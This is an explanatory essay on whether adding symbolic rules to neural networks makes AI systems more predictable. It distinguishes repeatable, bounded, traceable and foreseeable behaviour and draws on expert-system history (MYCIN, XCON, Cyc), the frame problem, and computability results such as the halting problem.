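# Whether symbolic reasoning components make neural-network-based AI systems more predictable

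## What do "symbolic", "neural" and "predictable" mean?

A symbolic AI system reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for things in the world. A neural network instead computes its output with numerical weights learned from data. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system uses both to produce its output. According to Scientific American, symbolic systems were among the leading approaches in early AI but fell far behind the more flexible neural networks in the early 2010s. Neural networks now underlie the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Academic papers charted by Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland suggest that interest in combining the two approaches has grown since about 2021. One reason people give for combining them is that the symbolic part should make a system easier to predict. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "predict" means, because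 the word covers several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

### Rules, networks and training

A symbol is a token, such as the word `pedestrian`, that a programmer has chosen to stand for something. A rule links symbols, such as "if `pedestrian` is true, then `stop` is true". An inference applies a rule to existing facts to get a new one, here `stop`. This step depends only on the rule's form, so replacing `pedestrian` with `x17` throughout the program would make it harder for people to read but would not change how it runs. The link between the symbol and actual people in the road is called the symbol's grounding, and logic does not provide it.

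A neural network takes numbers in and gives numbers out. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which start out random. For each training example, the training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, pointed out in *Neurosymbolic AI* (Communications of the ACM, 2022) that this procedure basically requires every module in the system to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in a weight must produce a small, calculable change in the output. An ordinary if-then rule doesn't meet this requirement because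 its answer changes abruptly, so builders of hybrid systems have had to devise special training methods.

### One car, three designs

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a driving example simplified from a real dataset of dashcam images. The car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. In logical notation this is

(red_light ∨ pedestrian) ⇔ stop

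where ∨ means "or" (including the case of both) and ⇔ means "if and only if". Both halves of the "if and only if" do some work. The "if" forbids driving on when there is a red light or a pedestrian. The "only if" forbids stopping on a clear road, and without it a car that never moved would obey the rule perfectly.

As a rule program, the car's decision takes four lines:

```
if red_light or pedestrian:
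    stop
else:
    go
```

The program has four possible inputs, three of which lead to "stop" and one to "go", so anyone can check its whole behaviour in a minute. But it cannot observe the road, so a person or another system has to set `red_light` and `pedestrian` to true or false before it can run.

The second design is a network trained on dashcam images, each labeled "stop" or "go". Given a new image, it outputs a number near 1 for "stop" and near 0 for "go". Nobody has to enter the facts for it, but it contains no explicit statement of the rule. It may have learned something equivalent to the rule, or it may have learned to respond to something that merely coincides with the rule in the training images, such as the brake lights of the car in front. Its builders can test for this, but they cannot tell simply by inspecting the weights.

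In the hybrid, a network handles perception and the rule determines the action. The network outputs concepts, which are named intermediate facts such as "pedestrian present". In an example from Marconato and colleagues, its output for one image is a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The simplest way to apply the rule is to round each number to true or false, which gives a red light, no pedestrian and therefore "stop". Probabilistic logic instead keeps the uncertainty by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts for which the rule requires a stop. If the concepts are independent, the chance of neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

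A hybrid that strictly enforces the rule gives zero probability to any action that contradicts it, judged by the concepts the network outputs. If the network classifies the road as clear while a child is crossing, applying the rule correctly still yields "go". Marconato and colleagues add that developers usually train such systems on the final action alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. That training doesn't directly check whether the number named "pedestrian" indicates that a pedestrian is present.

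A hybrid can be symbolic-first or neural-first. A symbolic-first design has explicit knowledge and reasoning at its core, with learned perception attached. In a self-driving car, this would mean that a rule book decides how to drive and a network supplies the information about the surroundings that the rules need. A neural-first design has a trained network at its core, with or without rules or tools around it. A car driven by a network, with a rule that overrides it at red lights, would be neural-first.

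### Four senses of "predictable"

Published definitions of predictability mostly concern what people can know beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" in its discussion of trust in autonomous systems. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it as the extent to which one can anticipate a system's "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. *PredictaBoard* (2025) adapts this idea to language models, where the quantity to estimate is the probability of a valid output at some future time, given everything observed so far. But people who praise rules for their predictability often mean something weaker, so it helps to distinguish four senses.

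- Repeatable: the system gives the same output for the same input.
- Bounded: the system cannot produce outputs outside a stated set.
- Traceable: people can follow each output back through the steps that produced it.
- Foreseeable: people can say in advance what the system will do, including where it will fail.

A random-number generator shows how far repeatable is from foreseeable. Such a program starts from a number, the seed, and churns out a long sequence by fixed arithmetic. With the same seed it gives the same sequence every time, yet nobody who looks at the seed can name the thousandth number without running the program. The mathematics in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes this precise by measuring unpredictability relative to the forecaster's means. In its simpler form, for a single system without memory, the definition is

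Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is a task, s the system and u the user; V stands for the validity of the result and v for its observed value. A forecaster's method p̂ assigns probabilities to V, and S is a penalty for bad forecasts, for instance the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the outcome (1 or 0). E averages the penalty over cases, and F is the set of forecasting methods that are feasible with a given amount of time, data and computing. Q is the average penalty under the best method in F. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecaster who correctly says 0.7 still gets an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, because the outcome is random. For a fully deterministic system, Q drops to zero if F contains every computable function. People cannot use every computable function, so they still cannot predict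 the generator's output.

Repeatability also gives little reason to prefer rules to networks. A trained network with fixed weights does the same arithmetic on the same image each time, so it gives the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Language models often give varying answers because the software around them samples, which means it picks each next word at random, favouring the words the model rates as more likely. With sampling switched off, a language model can be repeatable too. A rule program's answers can also vary between runs if it breaks ties at random.

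A car that tosses a coin to choose between "stop" and "go" is bounded, since it can do nothing else, but its choice is neither repeatable nor foreseeable. Bounds are more useful when they tie the output to the situation, such as "never go when a pedestrian is reported". Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin gave Communications of the ACM the example of a bank transaction, where money that leaves one account must appear in another. A symbolic constraint can make a neural network obey this rule, but we can't tell from the constraint which transfers the network will make or whether the customer wanted them.

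Traceability helps people explain what a system has already done, which is different from predicting what it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and holds that the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether anyone can explain it afterwards. A program with ten thousand interacting rules could print a complete justification for every conclusion and still surprise its programmers daily. Conversely, passengers may learn that a system they can't inspect always fails on mountain roads, and plan around it. Traceability also depends on what counts as a step. A list of every multiplication in a network is a trace in a thin sense, but the numbers aren't labelled with meanings, so a passenger would learn nothing from it. A hybrid's trace can at least include steps such as "red light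 reported, therefore stop", which are useful as long as the report is correct.

"Foreseeable" is the most demanding sense of "predictable" and the closest to the published definitions. It does not require knowing every detail of the output. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech may want the wording to be a surprise, and needs to know only whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid offending people.

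Accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right, is different from all four senses. A program that always stops the car is foreseeable, repeatable, bounded and traceable, but useless. Under the formula above, a system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, because a forecaster who always predicts failure is never wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems that each score 62.5% over the same range of journeys. For system A, a good forecast of success requires knowing only how winding the road is. For B it requires knowing only how foggy it is, and for C and D it requires both. E and F show no simple pattern, and may have none at all. A passenger would have good reason to prefer A to F, although an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally.

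Robustness is a separate property, meaning that a system keeps performing correctly when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or tampered with. A self-driving car that fails in every fog is not robust, but its owner can foresee the failures and avoid using it in fog. Conversely, a car could make 95% of its decisions correctly in sun, fog and snow, but with errors so irregular that nobody could predict the next one. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, lists the two properties separately in its definition of a trustworthy system. Such a system must be robust to disturbances, including hostile ones, and "predictable with respect to some specification and models of fitness". A specification is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do, so part of the second requirement seems closer to bounded than to foreseeable behaviour.

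### The claim and the objections to it

The claim to be tested is that a neural network joined to explicit rules, logic or checking behaves more predictably than a network alone. People can read a rule before the system runs, and a strictly enforced rule can exclude an output. In its call for proposals, DARPA (2022) wrote that symbolic approaches "can be assured" but are not robust to the uncertainties of the real world, while learned ones lack transparency and robustness. Its programme seeks hybrids with the strengths of both. Critics answer that hand-written rules cover only the cases their writers imagined, a weakness familiar from the expert systems of the 1980s. Asim Munawar, a program director of neurosymbolic AI at IBM who works on hybrids himself, told Communications of the ACM that encoding all human knowledge by hand "has been tried and failed". Also, if the network does not report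 a child, the system stays repeatable, traceable and obedient to its rule but still does something nobody expected. LeCun denied that networks need a specific mechanism for manipulating symbols, expected many of their known problems to disappear with more generic training, and regarded explainability as a "non-issue".

### Kinds of hybrid

Neurosymbolic AI has no agreed boundary. Belle and Marcus argue for the approach in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* but concede that it is a "broad church". A common classification comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet explain his notation roughly as follows.

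- Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic: symbols go in, a network processes them, and symbols come out, as in machine translation.
- Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program calls a network for pattern recognition, as when a game-playing program consults a learned estimate of how good a position is.
- Neuro|Symbolic: a network runs first and a symbolic stage works on its output. The hybrid car belongs here.
- Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro: builders compile rules into the training of a network.
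- Neuro_{Symbolic}: a fixed symbolic scheme, such as a set of constraints or a closed vocabulary, interprets or limits the network's predictions.
- Neuro[Symbolic]: the network's own architecture contains explicit reasoning steps.

Predictability depends a great deal on whether the rules still apply when the system runs, as they do in the hybrid car. If rules only shaped the training, there may be nothing at run time to stop an output that breaks them. Some researchers nonetheless dislike keeping the two parts separate. Munawar called separate neural and symbolic systems that communicate "not the right approach", and IBM worked on networks in which every element is both neural and symbolic.

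Authors also disagree about whether using tools makes a neural network neurosymbolic. Kautz's first type includes even an ordinary language model, which turns words into words. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that researchers often misapply the label to methods with no structured symbolic framework. They accept only networks integrated with components such as solvers, logical rules or state-action schemas. For Mättas and colleagues, calling an outside tool counts only when the network produces something explicit, such as a query, a program or a proof, that a symbolic component then runs or checks. A language model that writes a database query for a query engine therefore qualifies, but one that fetches a web page does not. Kautz's University of Virginia page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the subject as giving large language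 models the ability to use formal reasoning tools, and lists his 2025 article "Tools Are All You Need". These views may differ less than that title suggests, since a language model that gives a solver a formal problem would satisfy both Kautz and his stricter colleagues. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, are harder to classify, and people still dispute whether their success should be credited to symbolic methods at all.

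## Why did hand-written rules prove brittle?

From the mid-1950s to the 1980s, much AI research went into programs that consisted of symbols and explicit rules, with no learned component. Some early ones proved theorems in logic or solved algebra word problems. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built several such programs, put forward the hypothesis that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used the term "physical symbol system" for anything, brain or computer, that stores symbols as physical patterns, combines them into larger structures and runs processes that turn those structures into new ones. They were claiming that a large enough and suitably organised system of this kind could be intelligent, and that anything intelligent, including people, would turn out to be such a system.

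The expert systems that businesses took up in the 1980s had a narrower aim. Each held the knowledge of specialists in one field, such as infectious disease, and applied it to individual cases. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik observed in *Expert Systems* (1986) that systems built on experts' explicit knowledge mostly used "canned problem-solving tactics". Programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems, and only researchers used them.

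### How a production system runs

Many expert systems were production systems, which have a store of if-then rules (the "productions"), a working memory for the facts of the current case, and an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University used this design for R1, a program that worked out how to assemble customers' orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes the interpreter's cycle roughly as follows.

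1. Match: the interpreter compares the conditions of every rule with working memory and collects the rules whose conditions all hold.
2. Choose: if several rules qualify, the interpreter selects one by fixed criteria.
3. Fire: the interpreter carries out the rule's actions, which add facts to working memory or change facts already there. Then it returns to the first step.

The program stops when no rule's conditions hold. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) includes, in English translation, a rule for a disk drive that has two ports and no controller yet. If two controllers of the right type are free, the rule assigns the drive to both. Suppose another rule assigns any disk drive to any single free controller. Both rules match a two-port drive. The interpreter then applies the rule that matched all the facts the other did and more, on the assumption that the more specific rule suits the situation better.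 The drive gets two controllers, working memory lists it as assigned, and neither rule matches it on the next cycle. A programmer can therefore add an exception by writing a more specific rule, without changing the general one. In a trial on 50 orders, R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules per order.

MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, used similar rules but ran them backwards. It started from a question, such as which organism was causing an infection, looked up the rules that could answer it, and asked the doctor for any facts those rules needed.

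### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's drug choices with those of doctors for meningitis cases whose cause had not yet been identified. The researchers had already tested MYCIN on blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the study was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

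For the new study, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial infection. MYCIN, five faculty specialists at Stanford, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

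| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

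MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows that the ten prescribers differed in quality (p < 0.01), but not that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. They name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. Everyone's scores were rather low because the judges often disagreed. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, as had four of the eight judges.

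Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to thoroughness. Once someone has entered a rare disease into the knowledge base, the program checks for it in every case, while a doctor may not think of it. Repeatable behaviour is an advantage here. Of the seven prescriptions in the study that missed a treatable cause, five were for the same patient with tuberculous meningitis. But all ten patients had meningitis, and MYCIN's builders said its knowledge of that disease was more comprehensive than most physicians'. The study couldn't show how the program would respond to a patient with something else.

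### R1 in the factory

R1 had a harder test, because DEC began using it on real orders in January 1980. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. R1 took an order, added any missing parts and produced diagrams showing where everything went.

The first version had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. From its mistakes on harder orders, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later, in September 1979, it had about 750 rules. He estimated that handling special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

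That autumn six experts examined R1's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected the rules and component descriptions, R1 then configured the faulty orders correctly, and people at DEC expected it soon to get at least 90% of orders right. Yet between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott writes that these divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data-entry errors, and confusion by the person reporting. If the split was exactly even, the first three causes, which were faults in R1 itself, affected about 24% of orders, the same rate as the experts' 12 mistakes in 50 orders. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and orders had grown more complex by then, but the trial's first run seems to have been a far better forecast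 than the successful rerun. McDermott's explanation is that R1 had processed "only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders". He estimated that the task offered an average of three possible paths at each of about 1,000 steps, so 50 orders could cover very few of the combinations.

Some of the trouble came from unexamined assumptions. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and R1 was designed to add the missing components. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made it less useful. His plant assembled what it could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so it had no use for a diagram with extra parts. The early R1 also laid out all the cabinets in a straight line, as if every customer's room were long enough, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables.

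DEC gradually took over the program, which it called XCON. A rewrite in 1980 cut the rules to about 500, but by December there were 850. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by a DEC employee, Polit, gives the total a few years later as 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and recalled that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200 rules. About half of them changed every year, or around a dozen every working day. They described XCON's performance as satisfactory but said it was becoming increasingly difficult to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language.

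XCON was still a commercial success, in large part because people kept revising its rules. A teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, credits it with processing 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95–98% and savings of about $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, but they fit other accounts that DEC relied heavily on the program.

The production rules caused part of the maintenance burden. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment at AT&T. Its builders kept the product descriptions in a separate knowledge base, written in a language whose software checks for contradictions. This let them catch many inconsistencies before the program went into use, and engineers with little training could follow the descriptions. But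 some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, and the programmers had no control over the timing. Checking for contradictions could not reveal that a consistent description was out of date.

### Advice for a cholera patient

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called expert systems "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He meant that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned, and that they usually failed to recognise their own limitations. His example was MYCIN, which would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes a rapid loss of fluids, and the patient would most likely die from it long before the two weeks were over.

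Tetracycline does work against cholera bacteria, so the rule that produced this advice was not exactly false. But the program had no account of what happens to a patient during treatment. McCarthy's list of the kinds of things MYCIN could represent has bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, explains that the rules chose a treatment from the facts entered without predicting its effects. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about those effects, but only their conclusions went into the program. Canned tactics in general have this weakness, because they work as long as the experts' reasons for them still apply, and the program has no record of those reasons.

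MYCIN did reject some inputs. It was finished before researchers understood Legionnaires' disease, so its vocabulary lacked the bacterium responsible. MYCIN printed "unrecognized response" for new bacteria like this one. A program can easily detect a missing word because the lookup fails. In the cholera case, the lookup succeeded and the program had a recommendation to give, so it ran normally.

How much this mattered depended on the doctor. McCarthy thought a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. In the discussion after the lecture, included in *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the physician was "supposed to supply the common sense" and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. Some of the experts he consulted would have been happy for doctors to buy the program if somebody kept its knowledge up to date, but others considered it unusable outside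 experiments because it could not recognise its own limitations. By 1984 nobody had put MYCIN into routine use.

### Why adding rules was not enough

Adding a rule about fluids would fix the advice for cholera, but there were deeper reasons to expect similar failures.

One is the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule about the everyday world. The self-driving car's rule says to stop if there is a pedestrian. The programmers would soon need an exception for pedestrians on the pavement, and another for a police officer who is standing in the road and waving the car on. Then they would need an exception to that exception, for a child who runs out while the officer is waving. The rule starts to look like this:

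pedestrian ∧ ¬on_pavement ∧ ¬officer_waving ∧ … ⇒ stop

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". The dots are the problem.

Logicians made progress on how to write exceptions down. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that new assumptions never cancel an old conclusion. Everyday reasoning doesn't work like that. In McCarthy's example, you learn that he has a car and conclude that you could ask him for a lift. You drop the idea when you hear that the car is being repaired, and take it up again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. To formalise such reasoning, McCarthy developed a method called circumscription, which assumes that a property applies to as few things as the stated facts allow. A common way to use it is to write

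bird(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x) ⇒ flies(x)

and to assume that as few birds as possible are abnormal. A programmer can later add that penguins are abnormal without changing the rule, and can add exceptions to the exceptions in the same way.

This makes a growing list of exceptions manageable, but people still have to discover the exceptions. Until someone enters penguins as an exception, the program concludes that they fly by the same steps it uses for sparrows. The method treats unlisted exceptions as nonexistent. That assumption is sensible, since the program could conclude little without it, but it also means that the program gives no sign when its list is too short.

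McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. It concerns how to state what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot moves a red box. A logical description of the action gives the box's new position, but it does not follow from this that the box is still red, or that the door is still shut. A programmer could add a statement for each such fact, for instance

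colour(box, s) = red ⇒ colour(box, result(move, s)) = red

where s is the situation before the move and result(move, s) is the situation after it. But most actions leave most things alone, so a program with 50 actions and 200 properties might need nearly 10,000 of these statements.

Production systems largely avoid the problem by convention, because a fact stays in working memory until a rule changes it. This suited R1 well, since the computer it was configuring existed only as an order and its parts didn't change while R1 arranged them. A patient's condition, by contrast, changes whether or not a rule fires. McCarthy pointed out that the methods he knew described an event by the situation it produced, which left out simultaneous events. In the cholera patient, the antibiotic is killing the bacteria while the damaged intestines are still losing fluid. Logicians have since found compact ways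 to state what stays the same, but these generally require someone to have listed everything that could make a difference.

### Getting knowledge out of experts

Even in a narrow field, experts found it hard to say what they knew. McDermott showed them R1's output and asked what was wrong with it. He reports that when an expert found a problem, the discussion always led to a description of when R1's action was inappropriate and what it should have done, and often to several related rules. But the experts were poor judges of what they had left out. For two parts of the task, they swore they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as ordinary fixed procedures. The experts were mistaken, and the procedures were replaced with rules when R1 was rewritten.

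The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the difficulty went much deeper than interviewing technique. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, he argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules, even unconsciously. Long experience lets them see what a situation calls for, and the rules they give when asked are closer to what they would teach a beginner. On this view, more interviews would yield more rules without ever capturing the expertise. Dreyfus therefore rejected Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence has to consist of symbol manipulation, and gave a reason to doubt that symbol manipulation would be enough.

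MYCIN and DEC's configuration program only partly support Dreyfus. MYCIN's rules came from specialists and matched specialists on difficult cases, which is hard to reconcile with the view that rules can capture only a beginner's knowledge. As Dreyfus would expect, DEC's experts could recognise a bad configuration more easily than they could say in advance what made a good one. But they could state the missing knowledge once they saw the mistake, so it could be written as rules. Both programs, however, did narrow jobs and relied on people for everyday understanding, which Dreyfus thought least suited to rules.

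Whichever view of expertise is right, McDermott's experience suggests that failures are hard to foresee, because experts may be able to state a rule only after seeing a program go wrong without it. McDermott worried that many of R1's supporters at DEC did not realise that it "will always make mistakes", as human experts do.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, accepted that expert systems were brittle but thought that more knowledge would fix this. In his view, people rarely fail as abruptly as MYCIN did because, when their specialist knowledge runs out, they use general knowledge or an analogy with something familiar. A program that contained general facts about the body, such as that people die if they lose too much fluid, might detect that two weeks of tetracycline was not an adequate treatment for cholera.

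Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down commonsense knowledge. According to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Cyc created the first large-scale database of such knowledge. Its staff wrote the contents as statements in logic, which dealt with one of McCarthy's complaints about production rules, that each rule ties a fact to a single procedure. People can use the fact that colliding objects often make a noise to make a noise, avoid one or explain one.

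By mid-2004 Cyc contained more than 2.2 million facts and rules about more than 250,000 terms, or about nine per term. That seems low, because people know a lot about even simple events. McCarthy remarked that everyone knows that if he spilled the glass of water on his podium, the glass would break and the water would spill within a fraction of a second, and nothing would splash as far as ten feet. Cyc could infer more than the average suggests, because a general statement about liquids applies to water, milk and everything else in the category, but there was still no obvious way to tell how many statements would be enough.

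Lenat and his colleagues hoped that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc could acquire much of the rest by reading. Twenty years into the project, its staff were designing tools to let thousands of untrained volunteers contribute, so they evidently still wanted much more human help. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour work on explicit commonsense knowledge, noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents and limitations. Without one, it is difficult to say whether Cyc made programs less brittle or only moved the point at which they fail. More than 50 researchers have since met at a workshop to discuss what kind of knowledge resource AI needs. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, which came out of that meeting, acknowledges Cyc's pioneering role but proposes an open framework to which many contributors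 could add modules and test them in practical applications. This suggests that the researchers do not think Cyc has solved the problem.

### Traces without warnings

MYCIN and R1 were repeatable and traceable. MYCIN could explain its reasoning to a doctor, and when an expert criticised one of R1's configurations, McDermott could find the rule responsible and either change it or split it in two. These repairs became harder as the rules multiplied and began to interact, but engineers could still inspect the rules.

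An explanation of the cholera advice, however, would have looked much like one for good advice. The doctor has reported an organism and tetracycline kills that organism, so MYCIN recommends tetracycline. Someone who checked each step would find nothing wrong, because the mistake was that the advice left out fluids. MYCIN's measures of uncertainty did not help either, because they measured how strongly the evidence supported a diagnosis, not whether the rules were adequate for the patient. DEC had an experienced employee examine R1's diagrams before technicians built anything from them.

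## Can people predict a rule system better than a neural network?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2011) make a well-known argument for readable methods. They imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The bank has hidden the applicants' race from the program, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the program is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, an auditor may be able to see that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in very poor areas.

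A decision tree is a flow chart of questions. The first might be whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount, and each answer determines the next question until the path ends in "approve" or "reject". A learning algorithm usually picks the questions from past data, but people can still read each path as an if-then rule, which they can't do with a neural network's weights.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want algorithms that take over social functions to be "predictable to those they govern". They compare this with stare decisis, the legal principle that judges should follow earlier decisions where possible. The principle lets people sign contracts knowing how the courts will treat them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list predictability separately from transparency, and they praise decision trees only for being transparent.

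Someone who can read a procedure may still be unable to work out what it will do. In the mortgage story, the bank knew that race was not among the program's inputs, but it drew a false conclusion from this about the results. A readable tree would also do little to help applicants predict its decisions if the bank kept it secret. Lawyers predict judges' decisions partly by comparing new cases with old ones, and people could do the same with a neural network if they had a record of its past decisions and it treated similar cases alike.

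### What no general method can work out

Even someone with the full text of a program can't always tell what it will do. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

If a program, H, could always determine whether any given program would stop on a given input, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would stop with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

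In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs compute. He proved that no general method can determine whether a program's results have a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, no checker can tell, for every driving program, whether the program will ever output "go" when there is a pedestrian. Given any program P, one could write a driving program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, outputs "go" whatever is on the road. This driving program is dangerous if and only if P finishes, so a checker that worked on every driving program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

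These theorems are more of a problem for general rule systems than for simple networks. A production system whose rules can keep adding new items to working memory can simulate any program, so the theorems fully apply to it. An image classifier does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. It has a finite number of possible input images, so someone could in principle check them all, although there are far too many to check in practice. A language model that can keep generating text and taking it back as input without limit is more like the production system.

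The two theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. They don't show that any particular program is unpredictable, and the four-line driving program, with its four possible inputs, remains easy to analyse. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be very useful.

Programmers can also avoid the problem by using a language that expresses less. A finite decision table lists every combination of conditions and the action for each, so a computer can check any property by going through the rows. Datalog, a rule language for databases, is more powerful but still limited. These two Datalog rules, written in near-English, find out which towns a driver can reach:

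```
reachable(X, Y) if road(X, Y)
reachable(X, Z) if reachable(X, Y) and road(Y, Z)
```

With 100 towns there are only 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible facts of the form "Y is reachable from X". Each round of inference adds at least one new fact or ends the process, so the program has to stop. The number of possible facts is limited because basic Datalog rules can only combine names that are already in the database. For the same reason, the program can't add up the length of a route, which would mean creating new numbers. Even for Datalog, no general method can determine whether two programs would give the same answers for every possible database.

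### Three rules at a junction

A program can be easy to analyse in theory and still surprise people. For example, a car might have three rules: "red light, stop", "emergency, go" and "pedestrian, stop". If none applies, the car goes. If rules conflict, it follows the one with the highest priority. R1's method of preferring the more specific rule would not resolve these conflicts, because each rule has only one condition.

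There are eight possible situations. In five of them, the order of the rules makes no difference. The other three are emergencies with a red light, a pedestrian or both:

| Priority, highest first | Emergency and red light | Emergency and pedestrian | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, then the others in either order | go | go | go |
| Red light, emergency, pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
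| Pedestrian, emergency, red light | go | stop | stop |
| Emergency last, after the others in either order | stop | stop | stop |

An ambulance service would probably want the third row, where the car may pass a red light but doesn't drive at people. In the second row, the car waits at a red light on an empty road, but goes at a green light even when someone is crossing. All four rows use the same three reasonable-sounding rules in different orders. Someone who knows the rules but not their order can predict the car's behaviour in most situations, but not in the most important ones.

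Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible situations. With 30 conditions there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 situations, and a person who examined one per second without stopping would need 34 years. A computer that checked a million per second would finish in about 18 minutes, but with 60 conditions it would need more than 36,000 years. XCON had thousands of rules, though many of them were unrelated to each other.

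People don't always need to go through the situations, however. If the pedestrian rule comes first in a strict order of priority, anyone can see that the car will stop whenever the program registers a pedestrian, whatever the other 29 conditions are. A reader can sometimes establish one important property of a large program by looking in one place, and a network's weights usually have no such place. But this advantage depends on how the programmers arranged the rules. If any of several hundred rules could override the pedestrian rule, the reader would have to check them all.

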